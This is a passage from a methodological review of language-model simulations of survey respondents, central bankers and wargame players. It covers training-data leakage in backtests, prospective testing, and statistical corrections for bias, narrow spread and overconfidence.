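Even a perfect prediction of experts' moves in a wargame might not hold in a real crisis. The players in Lamparth and colleagues' game risked no lives or careers, and they chose from a printed list of options, which most real officials don't do. The players' first moves also had no effect on the second briefing, and China's behaviour followed a script. The game therefore left out the interaction between opponents that seems to have made Green's role-plays accurate.

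A wargame's design can also change how aggressively people play. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human and ethical consequences of war. If so, a model that accurately predicted players' decisions in an abstract game could overestimate how readily real leaders would escalate.

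Green's experiments are more useful here because they compared simulations with real decisions, but only one of them, the water dispute, involved an international military crisis. Syria had dammed the Euphrates, and Syria and Iraq were massing troops on their border. Nine of ten role-plays ended as the real dispute did, with Syria releasing more water, which is an impressive result but comes from a single crisis.

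There are few real crises on which to score predictions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) cites the scarcity of real-world data as a reason to use wargames. If one system predicts 60 percent of crisis decisions correctly and another predicts 40 percent, researchers would need around 90 unrelated crises to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Past crises could add cases, but a model's training data may include how they ended.

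Strikes, takeover bids and trade disputes are much more common than military crises, and they also involve opponents who react to each other. Green recommended more research on conflicts that are still unresolved. Before each dispute ends, researchers could record predictions from a model, from human role-players and from specialists using their own judgment. A few dozen such disputes would show whether simulated interaction works as well with language models as it did with students, although success in predicting pay talks would be weaker evidence about decisions to go to war.

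## Testing whether the model already knows the answer

Most of the results so far come from backtests, whose accuracy means little if leakage has already given the model information about the responses.

### Routes of leakage

The simplest way for the answer to reach a model is through its training text. Newspapers and official statements describe every Fed decision, so a model asked today to predict the June 2022 vote may be able to repeat the published result.

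Training text can also describe what happened after the date being simulated. Suppose a researcher simulates the finance chief of a retail chain in 2018, and the chain went bankrupt in 2020. Nobody published the executive's survey answers, but the model may associate the company with failure and make the persona gloomier than the real person was. This kind of leakage is hard to spot because it can make predictions worse as well as better.

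If the system can search the web, it may find pages written after the information cutoff, or old pages that someone has since updated. Date filters catch only some of these.

Researchers can also let the outcomes influence the prompt by trying several prompts on the same past responses and keeping the one that scores best. Even a model that remembers nothing would appear to improve. The simulated Fed committee, for example, was revised between two tests on nearly the same meetings. The usual protection is to choose the prompt using one set of responses and test it on another.

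### Telling a model to ignore the future

Many studies rely on an instruction such as "use only information available on 15 February 2024", which leaves any later information in the model.

In *Representative Agents in Disguise*, Rillo (2025) told a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to answer as a person in June 2010 and asked whether Donald Trump had been elected president. The model answered "no", which was correct for 2010, but it wrote in its reasoning that Trump was elected in 2016, after the survey date. Researchers sometimes use questions like this to check that a model is obeying the date cutoff, and this model's answer would have passed.

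Rillo then had two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3, forecast inflation and list economic risks for the coming year. Each gave 250 replies dated June 2018 and 250 dated June 2019. None of the 2018 replies contained "COVID-19" or "pandemic". For 2019, 0.4 percent of Qwen3's answers contained at least one of these terms, and 11.6 percent did when Rillo also counted the reasoning.

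Rillo's most striking figure, 95.6 percent, is much weaker evidence. It counts Qwen3's reasoning and uses a broader list of terms, including "supply chain", which many people worried about before the pandemic. By the same count, the rate was already 79.6 percent in the replies dated 2018. The 11.6 percent figure is more convincing, though some of those mentions may be reminders the model wrote to leave the pandemic out. That figure shows that the model had the information available, but it doesn't measure how much the information changed the inflation forecasts.

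Leakage can also involve small details that nobody would think to search for. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, remembers US economic statistics. Statistical agencies revise growth figures for years, so a forecaster at the time would have seen only the first version. When they asked the model for the first version, its answers resembled a blend of about two thirds first figure and one third revised figure.

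Crane and colleagues also told the model not to use data from later quarters. Even so, after they accounted for current, past and expected growth, the model's estimate for the current quarter was about 0.16 points higher for each percentage point of unexpected growth in the next quarter. This result covers 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020. It does not appear in a simpler analysis, and they call it preliminary.

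The model also made mistakes about when statistics had come out. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the researchers asked it for the latest month with published data for each of 13 major indicators. On 20.2 percent of days, most of the model's answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure was still unpublished. To reduce the opposite error, out-of-date answers, the researchers told the model to assume a release had happened if it was 51 percent sure. For consumer prices, this produced more premature answers and lower accuracy overall.

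A simulated central banker with the same confusion might vote on an inflation figure that the real one had not seen. Putting the actual figures in the prompt, as several of the simulations do, should reduce this problem.

A backtest can produce plausible results despite leakage. When Crane and colleagues told the model to forecast as if it were living in the past, its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it remembered. Yet it was about as accurate as professional forecasters, or somewhat more accurate. Crane and colleagues suggest that vague memories both help and mislead the model, so its forecasts are good but not implausibly good.

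### Asking the model to recall the outcomes

A more direct check is to ask the model for the outcome without providing any other data. Kazinnik and Sinclair did this with GPT-4o, the model behind their simulated Fed committee, and its answer was the correct rate change for 97.2 percent of meetings.

That figure corresponds to 212 of the 218 meetings in their backtest. Of those 218, 22 took place after the model's training cutoff in October 2023, and the Fed left rates unchanged at 16 of them. If the model remembered all 196 earlier decisions and predicted "no change" for every later one, it would score exactly 212. The published results don't show whether this happened, but the model could quite possibly recall every decision in its training data.

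A recall test can show that leakage is possible, but not that the simulation used what the model remembered. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that it did not, because nine of the ten largest errors were at meetings the model recalled correctly, including the emergency cut of March 2020. If the simulated members had been copying remembered decisions, they should have predicted such famous meetings accurately.

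This is good evidence against simple copying. It is weaker evidence against a vague memory in the model that rates rose quickly in 2022, which could help a simulation get the direction right even if it got the size wrong. The simulation got the direction right at 39 of the 40 meetings where the Fed raised rates.

### Comparing results before and after the training cutoff

If a model does better by remembering outcomes, its predictions should be less accurate for decisions made after its training text ends. Kazinnik and Sinclair found that the average error rose only slightly, from 8.2 basis points before the cutoff to 9.1 after it, and concluded that memory doesn't explain the results.

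With only 22 later meetings, however, the test could easily have missed a large difference. The published errors imply that the size of the error varied from meeting to meeting with a standard deviation of about 10.4 basis points. The standard error of the difference is therefore

10.4 × √(1/196 + 1/22) ≈ 2.3 basis points

The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 4 basis points to a rise of about 5.5. For the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise, the average error would have had to increase by about 6.5 basis points, to almost 15.

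The later meetings were also easier to predict. The Fed changed rates less often and usually in small steps, so a forecast of no change became much more accurate.

| Average error (basis points) | 196 meetings before the cutoff | 22 meetings after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| No change | 13.1 | 8.0 |

The simulation clearly beat this baseline before the cutoff but did slightly worse than it afterwards. The results for direction are similar. Up to July 2023, the simulation was right at 92 percent of meetings, while always forecasting "no change" would have been right at 65 percent. From September 2023, the simulation was right at 18 of 23 meetings, and always forecasting "no change" would have been right at 17.

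Leakage would explain this pattern, but differences between the periods might too, so the comparison doesn't settle whether leakage is the cause. Between late 2015 and 2019, when the Fed also moved slowly, the simulation was right only 79 percent of the time, even though the training text covered all of those meetings.

A model's knowledge also declines gradually before its training cutoff. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's errors in recalling most statistics roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff, perhaps because books and papers about recent events had yet to appear. Comparing predictions about events just before and just after a cutoff would therefore understate the effect of memory.

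Some information may also enter a model after its stated cutoff. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) found signs of this in a Bank of England study, *Inflation attitudes of large language models*. They simulated British households with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo whose training text ends in September 2021, before UK inflation surged to its October 2022 peak. They checked the cutoff by asking the model about later events.

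Given only demographic facts, the simulated households of February 2023 estimated that prices had risen by 3.2 percent over the past year. Adding recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else to the prompt raised their average estimate to 10.8 percent. Real households said 8.6 percent, and the official figure was 9.2 percent. Since the model had no record of the surge, the increase must have come from the prompt. But even with this information, the simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with those of the matching individuals.

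The researchers then gave the demographic prompt to later OpenAI models. The average estimate rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later a model was released, even among models with the same stated cutoff. Anesti and colleagues suspect that later training based on users' preferences exposed the models to information about the surge. If GPT-4o was affected in the same way, even the 22 later Fed meetings are not a completely clean test.

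### Answers that nobody published

A response that has never been public is much less likely to have leaked to the model. The finance chiefs' individual survey answers have never been public, and Duke University's agreement with OpenAI bars the company from training on the data the researchers submit. This is the strongest protection against leakage in any large backtest described so far.

The model could still have learned about the answers in other ways. The survey's organizers publish quarterly reports, so it may have read that finance chiefs were generally pessimistic in a given quarter. That can't explain the whole result, because the predictions also distinguished between finance chiefs within the same quarter. A company's later success or failure could still affect its executive's persona, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out such indirect contamination.

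They tested for this with the survey of early 2020, setting the information cutoff at 14 February, a few weeks before the pandemic sent the world economy into recession. The model could search the web, but its predictions were no more pessimistic than in the preceding quarters. The real finance chiefs' answers showed little sign of the coming crisis either.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only one quarter and the event that a model could most easily recognise as off limits. The prompt also told the model to stay close to each person's earlier answers, which would have kept the predictions from falling even if the model had used some knowledge of the pandemic. A more demanding test would cover many smaller surprises by checking whether each quarter's predictions lean towards economic news from the next quarter, as Crane and colleagues did with growth figures.

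### Models trained only on older text

Another solution is to train a series of models, each on text up to a known date. To predict a response from March 2010, a researcher would use a model whose training text ends in 2009. Crane and colleagues cite two such series, one by Sarkar and one by He and colleagues. This keeps both the outcome and its aftermath out of the training text, as long as the text is dated correctly. It doesn't prevent leakage through web searches or tuning on the test set.

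The main drawback of these models is their limited ability. Crane and colleagues note that they are much smaller than commercial models and lack some of their capabilities. Graham and colleagues point out that training a new model for each date takes a great deal of computing power. Anesti and colleagues had trouble finding even an ordinary open model to replace GPT-3.5. Models trained later were unsuitable because they had been exposed to newer information, so they tried six whose training had ended earlier, with up to 30 billion parameters. All six had problems, though the larger models and those trained to follow instructions had fewer.

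If a date-limited model predicts worse than a commercial one, the reason may be less leakage or less ability. A fairer comparison would use two date-limited models of the same size, one trained on text ending just before the response being predicted and the other on text ending a year after it. If the later model predicted much better, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much leakage helps.

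### Recording predictions in advance

In a prospective test, researchers record predictions before the responses exist, so the model cannot have seen the outcome. Kazinnik and Sinclair cite *ChatMacro* (Alam and three co-authors, 2026) as a warning about relying on backtests instead. According to their summary, ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked competitive in backtests but became inaccurate when it had to forecast the real future. That study concerns inflation rather than people's responses, but the same thing could happen when a model predicts responses.

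A timestamp is useful only if it covers everything that could change the score. The timestamped record should include the model version, the prompt, the predictions, the baseline, the scoring rule and the conditions for annulling a question. It should also be public, because a team that privately records ten sets of predictions can publish only the best one.

The simulated Fed committee shows why it matters whether a prediction was made before the outcome was known. Its recorded predictions for the April and June 2026 meetings both got the direction wrong. After Kazinnik and Sinclair corrected the system, it got both meetings right, but the outcomes were already known by then. They rightly label the corrected results retrospective.

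A record of forecasts made before each meeting grows slowly. Even at eight meetings a year, it would take about nine years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 4 basis points in the average error, and GPT-4o will be long obsolete by then. Surveys provide many more responses at once.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues took advantage of this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), using an annual survey of Baltimore residents. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulate each of the 1,271 people who answered in 2025, based on their demographics and their answers to 258 questions. The simulated residents answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. The team registered the predictions and the analysis on 8 July 2026, before the new survey began, and 1,161 real residents later answered it.

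To test whether simulations could help survey designers choose between draft questions, the researchers ranked the questions, for example by average answer, and compared the simulated ranking with the real one. They also split the real respondents at random into two halves and compared the halves' rankings to show how much agreement was possible.

| Basis of the ranking | Correlation, simulated and real | Correlation, two halves of the real sample |
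|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Four of the six correlations passed the thresholds the team had set in advance, but those for variance and for the difference between conservatives and liberals did not. The two halves of the real sample barely agreed on the conservative-liberal difference either, so there was little to predict. Two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers reached correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer. The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether the survey's designers could have ranked the questions just as well.

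Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model may have seen the earlier results. When Bafna and colleagues left those ten out, the correlation for the average answer rose to 0.80, so memory of the 2024 results probably doesn't explain the model's success. The estimates are rough because there are so few questions. Even with all 22, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.90.

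The simulation was much worse at reproducing the answers themselves. The simulated and real distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. Even in a prospective test, a model can still give its personas too much general knowledge. In a separate question about local neighbourhoods, 56 percent of residents said they knew nothing about one called Homeland, while the simulation had predicted 4 percent.

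The 2026 survey went to a new sample of residents, so researchers couldn't check predictions for individuals. Its respondents also weren't chosen for their expertise. Graham and colleagues suggest testing their method live on future rounds of the finance chiefs' survey, which would address both limits. Their sample averages about 65 answers per quarter. Before the next round opens, they could register a prediction for each returning executive and use the average of that person's earlier answers as a baseline. Because all the executives in a round react to the same economic news, a convincing test would need several rounds, ideally including one that follows a shock.

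## Correcting bias, narrow spread and overconfidence

Many errors in simulated answers are systematic. If a system always guesses a few points too low, a researcher can measure the gap on past answers and add it to the next prediction. Simulated respondents have four common systematic errors, and correcting one can make another worse. The examples in the table come from the finance-chief predictions of Graham and colleagues.

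| Fault | Meaning | Finance-chief example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong level | Predictions are too high or too low on average | Simulated answers average 56.6, real ones 60.1 |
| Wrong scale | Predictions move too far or not far enough | Quarterly averages have a standard deviation of 9.5, against 6.7 for real ones |
| Too little disagreement | Simulated people answer too much alike | The dispersion ratio within a quarter is 0.75 |
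| Too much certainty about each person | The system's range for one person's answer is too narrow | Repeat runs differ by 2 or 3 points, but the typical error is about 17 |

### What level and scale cost

The mean squared error of a set of predictions splits into three parts:

Mean squared error = (gap between the averages)² + (1 − b)² × variance of the predictions + error that no straight line removes

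Here b is the slope of the real answers on the predictions. Graham and colleagues report a slope of 0.565 and standard deviations of 16.2 for the predictions and 17.6 for the answers. Those figures give

12.7 + 49.6 + 226.8 ≈ 289

Guessing the human average of 60.1 for everyone would give an error of about 310, and the raw predictions are only 7 percent better than that. Refitting them with a straight line removes the errors in level and scale and leaves an error of 227, which is 27 percent better than the constant guess. About four fifths of the error removed comes from scale and the rest from level.

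These errors were calculated from the published tables; Graham and colleagues do not report them. Both comparisons use hindsight, because the human average and the fitted line come from the same answers they are scored on. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to estimate the average and the line from earlier surveys.

The refitted line is

Corrected prediction = 28.2 + 0.565 × prediction

The correction line turns a prediction of 80 into 73 and a prediction of 30 into 45. But the slope varies with a person's history. It is 0.37 for people with no earlier answers, 0.60 for those with one to three and 0.74 for those with more, so a researcher should move predictions for people with no earlier answers much further towards the average. About 100 past answers would be enough to estimate the slope to within roughly 0.2 either way if they were independent. Answers from the same quarter are not independent,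 so the sample should cover many quarters.

A correction is also specific to one system and one question. In 2022, the simulated Fed committee predicted much smaller rate rises than the Fed made, so shrinking its predictions would have made them worse.

### Too much spread and too little

In the finance-chief data, the predictions vary too little within a quarter and too much between quarters. When the economy weakens, the model lowers nearly everyone's predicted score too much.

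The pattern is strongest for first-time respondents. Within a quarter, their dispersion ratio is 0.26, compared with 0.90 for people whose earlier answers are in the prompt. Over the whole period, however, the published slope and R-squared imply that predictions for first-time respondents varied about 0.86 times as much as their real answers. Most of that variation must therefore come from changes in the model's economic outlook between quarters, which shift everyone's predictions together.

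The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.43 between predictions and answers within a single quarter. To predict individuals as accurately as possible, the dispersion ratio should equal that correlation, so the actual ratio of 0.75 means the predictions are too spread out. They are still too uniform to reproduce a realistic panel, which would need a ratio close to 1. Refitting the regression line improves the predictions for individuals but lowers the dispersion ratio for the whole sample from 0.92 to 0.52.

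A researcher who wants a realistic panel can restore the missing variation by adding a randomly chosen past error to each corrected prediction. The panel then has about the right spread, but the added differences are random, so they don't help identify which finance chiefs are pessimistic.

### The dispute over the forecaster panel

The difference between variation within and between quarters may also explain why two teams describe the simulated Survey of Professional Forecasters differently. Hansen and colleagues write that the human and simulated distributions sometimes match almost perfectly, as in the one-quarter-ahead forecasts of unemployment and GDP from the third quarter of 2008. Graham and colleagues write that the simulated distributions are visibly more concentrated than the human ones in most of the quarters and variables that Hansen's team reports.

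The table of standard deviations in the same study seems to contradict both accounts. It lists differences between the human and simulated panels without indicating which was subtracted from the other. The row for consumer spending suggests the differences are simulated minus human, because the simulated forecasts for that variable were far too low. If so, the simulated forecasts were more spread out than the human ones on 16 of 22 variables one quarter ahead.

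The charts show four separate quarters, while the table appears to pool all 100, so its figures combine two variances:

Pooled variance ≈ average variance within a quarter + variance of the quarterly averages

A panel whose members agree with each other in each quarter but shift together between quarters can therefore look narrow in the charts and wide in the table. The finance-chief predictions come close to this. They vary too little within quarters and too much between them, and their pooled spread is nearly right. The inflation forecasts also fit this explanation. Hansen and colleagues note that the simulated forecasts responded more to the business cycle at short horizons, and their pooled standard deviation was 0.57 points higher one quarter ahead but only 0.04 points higher four quarters ahead.

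The charts are therefore better evidence than the table of how much forecasters disagree, and they support Graham and colleagues' reading. But four quarters are a small sample, and the standard deviation within each of the 100 quarters would settle the question. In the euro-area simulation, where Iadisernia and Camassa measured spread within each round, disagreement almost disappeared.

### Repeat runs do not measure uncertainty about a person

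Differences between repeat runs of one prompt measure sampling noise, not how much people who fit the same description differ.

GPT-5.4's three replies to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 2.2 points. If a user treated this as the uncertainty, the 95 percent range would extend about 4.4 points either side of the prediction. That range would contain the finance chief's real answer only about a fifth of the time, assuming the errors are roughly bell-shaped. More runs would not help, because averaging three had already reduced the noise to 1.5 percent of the variance in the predictions. The simulated security specialists also gave nearly identical answers across ten attempts.

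*Answering the persona, not the person* measures this overconfidence directly. The study built 14,000 simulated Europeans, each from the profile of one real respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The profiles explained 19 percent of the variance in the real answers. In the same units, they explained 62 percent in the answers simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 percent in those simulated with GPT-5-mini. Repeat runs added only 12 percent as much variation as the profiles leave unexplained in real people.

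A normal overall spread can hide this fault. The study's figures imply a dispersion ratio of about 0.94 for Gemini, which looks almost perfect, but only because two errors offset each other. Gemini exaggerated the differences between types of people and left out most of the differences between people of the same type.

### Why simulated people agree

Graham and colleagues, citing earlier work, link narrow spread to training on human feedback, in which developers reward the replies that people prefer. A model trained this way might learn to give the most widely acceptable answer. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It reports the dispersion ratio at successive stages of one model's training, using World Values Survey questions in twelve countries.

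| Stage of training | Dispersion ratio | Answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to continue text | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After training on example replies | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferred replies | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.60 | 50.6% |

In this model, at least, nearly all of the loss of spread came when the developers taught it to follow instructions by imitating example replies. Later training on preferences restored a little. The original model is not a good simulator either. Its average error was larger, and giving everyone each question's most common answer would have matched 52.6 percent of the answers, so some of its extra spread was probably noise. It also received the questions in a different format.

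*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports mixed effects from "abliteration", a technique that disables a model's trained refusals. The variance ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for OpenAI's gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Google's Gemma 3.

Another explanation is that the model gives the average answer for a type of person. Any good predictor with limited information does something similar. In the same study, random forests, a conventional statistical method, had a variance ratio of 0.72, within the language models' range of 0.67 to 0.85. The European profiles support this explanation too. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average answer of real people with the same profile, while the real people's own answers correlated with that average at only 0.44. Gemini's answers correlated at only 0.28 with the answers of the individuals it was simulating.

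The models also relied on a few cues, mainly personal values. When the researchers removed the most influential cue from the profile, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Relying on so few cues makes answers too consistent across topics. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated.

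The averaging explanation best fits the results for the finance chiefs. The model and its training were the same for everyone, yet the dispersion ratio was 0.26 without earlier answers and 0.90 with them. Training may determine how strongly a model falls back on the typical answer, but information about the individual did much to prevent this.

Using one model for every persona may also matter, because its mistakes affect the whole panel and don't cancel out when a researcher averages the answers. Bang and colleagues found that simulating sixteen separate personas was not consistently more accurate than asking the model once for the percentage choosing each option. Using a different model for each persona would only partly help, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

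### Widening a range until it covers

Conformal prediction replaces the model's own confidence with its record of errors. The researcher sets aside n past answers that played no part in fitting the system, calculates the size of each error and sorts them. For a 90 percent range:

k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up

Range = prediction ± the k-th smallest past error

With 99 past answers, a 90 percent range extends above and below the prediction by the 90th-smallest error. The method needs at least 9 past answers for a 90 percent range and 19 for a 95 percent range, though with so few the width is very uncertain. It doesn't require bell-shaped errors, but it does assume that the new case is interchangeable with the old ones, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool.

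For the finance chiefs, the refitted line leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a 90 percent range would be roughly 25 points either side of the prediction. That range covers half the scale, which accurately reflects how little the system can predict about one person.

The 90 percent coverage also holds only on average. If answers vary equally in every group, that range would cover the answers of about 95 percent of people with a long history but only 86 percent of newcomers. Calculating a separate range for each group fixes this, but each group needs enough past answers. The test answers should also come from many quarters, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter reacts to the same news.

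### Softening probabilities

For votes and multiple-choice answers, the usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

New pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If T is 2, a forecast of 90 percent "hold" and 10 percent "cut" becomes 75 and 25. The researcher picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on past answers. A few hundred answers are often enough because there is only one number to estimate. The order of the options never changes, so a system that wrongly ranks "hold" first will still rank it first, but less confidently. A probability of zero also stays at zero, so the researcher has to set a minimum probability before applying T.

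Language models have a setting, also called temperature, that controls how randomly they choose words. When Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 in a model fine-tuned on survey answers, the dispersion ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. At a setting of 1, a model samples from its unaltered probabilities, so this model's probabilities were already too concentrated. The result doesn't show whether a T fitted to real answers would help.

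The correction also depends on where the probabilities come from. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten open models, using 32 million simulated answers about politics. Asking the model to write down a probability for every option generally matched group distributions best. Reading the probabilities the model assigns to its next word often did worse. For votes in Germany's 2025 election, the share of answers in the wrong category was about 30 percentage points lower with written probabilities than with the simplest next-word method. Letting the model reason first did not consistently improve results. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may differ.

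### Training on real answers

Fine-tuning can correct several faults at once but needs far more data. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on part of a European questionnaire about personal values and tested it on questions it had not seen. The distance between real and simulated answer distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.073 without fine-tuning, 0.054 after training on 1,000 respondents and 0.024 after training on 28,268. The last figure comes from a larger test group, so the three figures are not strictly comparable. Even 1,000 respondents would be hard to recruit for most expert surveys.

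A model trained on one question at a time matched the distribution of answers to each question, but its simulated individuals were not believable because they gave unrelated answers to related questions. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second model on whole questionnaires to learn which answers go together. They then reweighted its simulated questionnaires until the distribution of answers to each question matched the first model's. This cut the error in a standard measure of consistency from 0.36 to 0.08 without making the distributions less accurate.

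Fine-tuning can also narrow the spread. Ziaei's most accurate model was trained to prefer each respondent's real answer over a different one. Training raised the share of answers it matched from 49.7 to 57.9 percent but lowered its dispersion ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio for Nigeria was 0.11. The goal of the training probably matters. Huang and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which rewards a model for giving each answer its true probability. Rewarding a preference for the right answer does less to preserve the probability of the others. But when Ziaei rewarded another model for matching the distribution, its ratio fell to 0.21, so a suitable goal doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the spread.

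### Adding a small human sample

If a researcher can question some real people, the simplest method is to count the simulation as a number of extra respondents:

Combined share = (n × real share + w × simulated share) ÷ (n + w)

Here n is the number of real respondents and w is the weight on the simulation. Bang and colleagues show that the best w is r, the number of real respondents the simulation is worth, and that the combined estimate is then worth n + r respondents. If 14 of 20 specialists (70 percent) expect a default, and a simulation worth 20 respondents gives 50 percent, the combined estimate is 60 percent.

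Sixteen language models were each as accurate as a sample of between 6 and 23 respondents on 961 older survey questions, and between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on both sets. The formula also worked on surveys that the researchers had not used to set the weights. Adding a combination of models to 5 real respondents gave an estimate as accurate as one from 29 respondents, and adding it to 100 gave the accuracy of 123. A simulation is therefore most useful when the human sample is tiny, as it is for many groups of experts. But all these surveys covered the general public, and the equivalent number of respondents varied widely between surveys. Even for the best model, a tenth of the older questions accounted for half of the squared error. A researcher would need past expert surveys to estimate how many real experts a simulation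 is equivalent to.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample differently. It needs a simulated answer for everyone in the population of interest and real answers from some of them:

Estimate = real average − λ × (simulated average of those who answered − simulated average of everyone)

Suppose 50 finance chiefs give an average answer of 62. Their simulated answers average 57, while those of all 1,000 finance chiefs average 55. The 50 are apparently slightly more optimistic than the full group, so with λ at 0.58, the estimate falls by 0.58 × (57 − 55), to 60.8. If every simulated answer were 10 points too low, the error would cancel in the subtraction, whereas it would lower the weighted average.

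It relies instead on how well the simulated answers track differences between people. When simulated answers are plentiful, the best λ is the slope of the refitted line, and the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. With a correlation of 0.43, 65 real answers would be as informative as about 80 without the simulation. That assumes the model has equally good histories for the people who did not answer, which is optimistic. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that a simulation that gives nearly everyone the same answer adds nothing, even if its average is exactly right. The simulation comes close to doing this for first-time finance chiefs.

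The method also assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, tested a related correction that also models who responds, which requires a full list of the people invited and a record of who replied. When its assumptions about non-response held, the bias was small, though in some set-ups the 95 percent ranges contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. When people's willingness to answer depended on what their answer would have been, the ranges almost never contained the true value. Finance chiefs would cause this problem if they ignored a survey because their firms were struggling.

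A correction that improves the overall result can also make results worse for some groups. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Krsteski and colleagues in which a population-wide correction reduced the bias for non-Hispanic White respondents by 45 percent but increased it for women by 59 percent.

### Why more models do not replace people

Two models that make the same mistake will still make it after a researcher averages them. Bang and colleagues express this with the correlation ρ between two equally large errors:

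Gain from averaging two models = 2 ÷ (1 + ρ)

Gain from one related real answer = 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

In the first formula, ρ compares two models on one question. In the second, it compares one model's errors on two related questions, one of which has a known answer. If ρ is 0.8, adding a second model improves the estimate only as much as having 11 percent more respondents would, while using the known answer improves it as much as having 2.5 times as many.

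The real answer helps because it reveals the model's error:

Corrected estimate = real related answer + (simulated target − simulated related answer)

Suppose a model estimates that 50 percent of finance chiefs, and 60 percent of those in manufacturing, expect a recession. If a survey shows the overall figure is 40 percent, the corrected estimate for manufacturing is 50 percent. On 246 US poll questions, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for groups such as women or younger voters were as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the group. This correction raised that number to 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt raised it to 163.

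The same held for whole-population results. Claude Fable 5.2 alone predicted these polls as accurately as a sample of 31.2 respondents would. Adding twelve other models raised that figure to 32.7, and showing Claude the real results of three other questions from the same survey raised it to 38.5.

Different models' large errors also tend to be in the same direction. On the older surveys, when the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

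### When a correction fails after a shock

Every correction fitted to past answers assumes that the system will keep making the same errors. That assumption can still hold in a recession, but it fails when people change how they respond to news. Graham and colleagues warn that their model may have learned historical patterns that don't hold in new conditions.

The refitted line helps in ordinary quarters because the model overreacts. But if a banking crisis lowered finance chiefs' average optimism by 20 points and the model predicted the fall correctly, the line would shrink the predicted fall to about 11 points and create an error of 9. Similarly, if a shock pushed everyone's answer 20 points further from the prediction than usual, a 90 percent range of 25 points either side would contain only about 62 percent of the answers. Temperature scaling has the same weakness, since a T fitted to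 years of routine votes may be too low for an unusually divided committee.

A weighted average of simulated and real answers can become less accurate than the real answers alone. Suppose a simulation was as informative as 25 respondents in calm times but is only as informative as 5 after a shock. Combining it with 20 real answers at the old weight makes the expected squared error 43 percent larger than using just the real answers. Prediction-powered inference is more reliable in this case because it measures the simulation's error on people who answered after the shock, although the shock may also change who answers.

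Graham and colleagues' 93 quarters include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, so they could fit the line on the quarters before each event and test it on the quarters after, but they have not reported such a test. A change of model can also invalidate a correction. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that each model shifts its answers by a different amount, and the company behind GPT-5.4 can change the version that runs under that name without notice.

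A small new survey is the most direct check. If errors vary by about 15 points from person to person, the average error of 20 finance chiefs has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Twenty answers would usually be enough to detect a 10-point shift in the level, but re-estimating the slope would take far more.

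## Predicting expert judgments that no event will settle

Some questions that experts answer will never have an observable outcome. For example, governments want to know how much AI adds to the yearly damage from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nobody can observe the same year without AI, so no event will show whose estimate was right. A system can still predict what a particular expert would say. But careful estimates can take hours or weeks, so there are few to test the predictions against. A system that predicted the estimates perfectly would also repeat the experts' mistakes.

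### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a hundred research papers need a verdict from a trusted reviewer who has time for ten. In prediction-augmented evaluation, a design from 2018, forecasters (people or AI systems) predict the reviewer's verdict on all hundred. The organisers then draw ten papers at random for the reviewer to judge, and score the forecasters on those ten. The forecasts for the other ninety serve as estimates of what the reviewer would have said.

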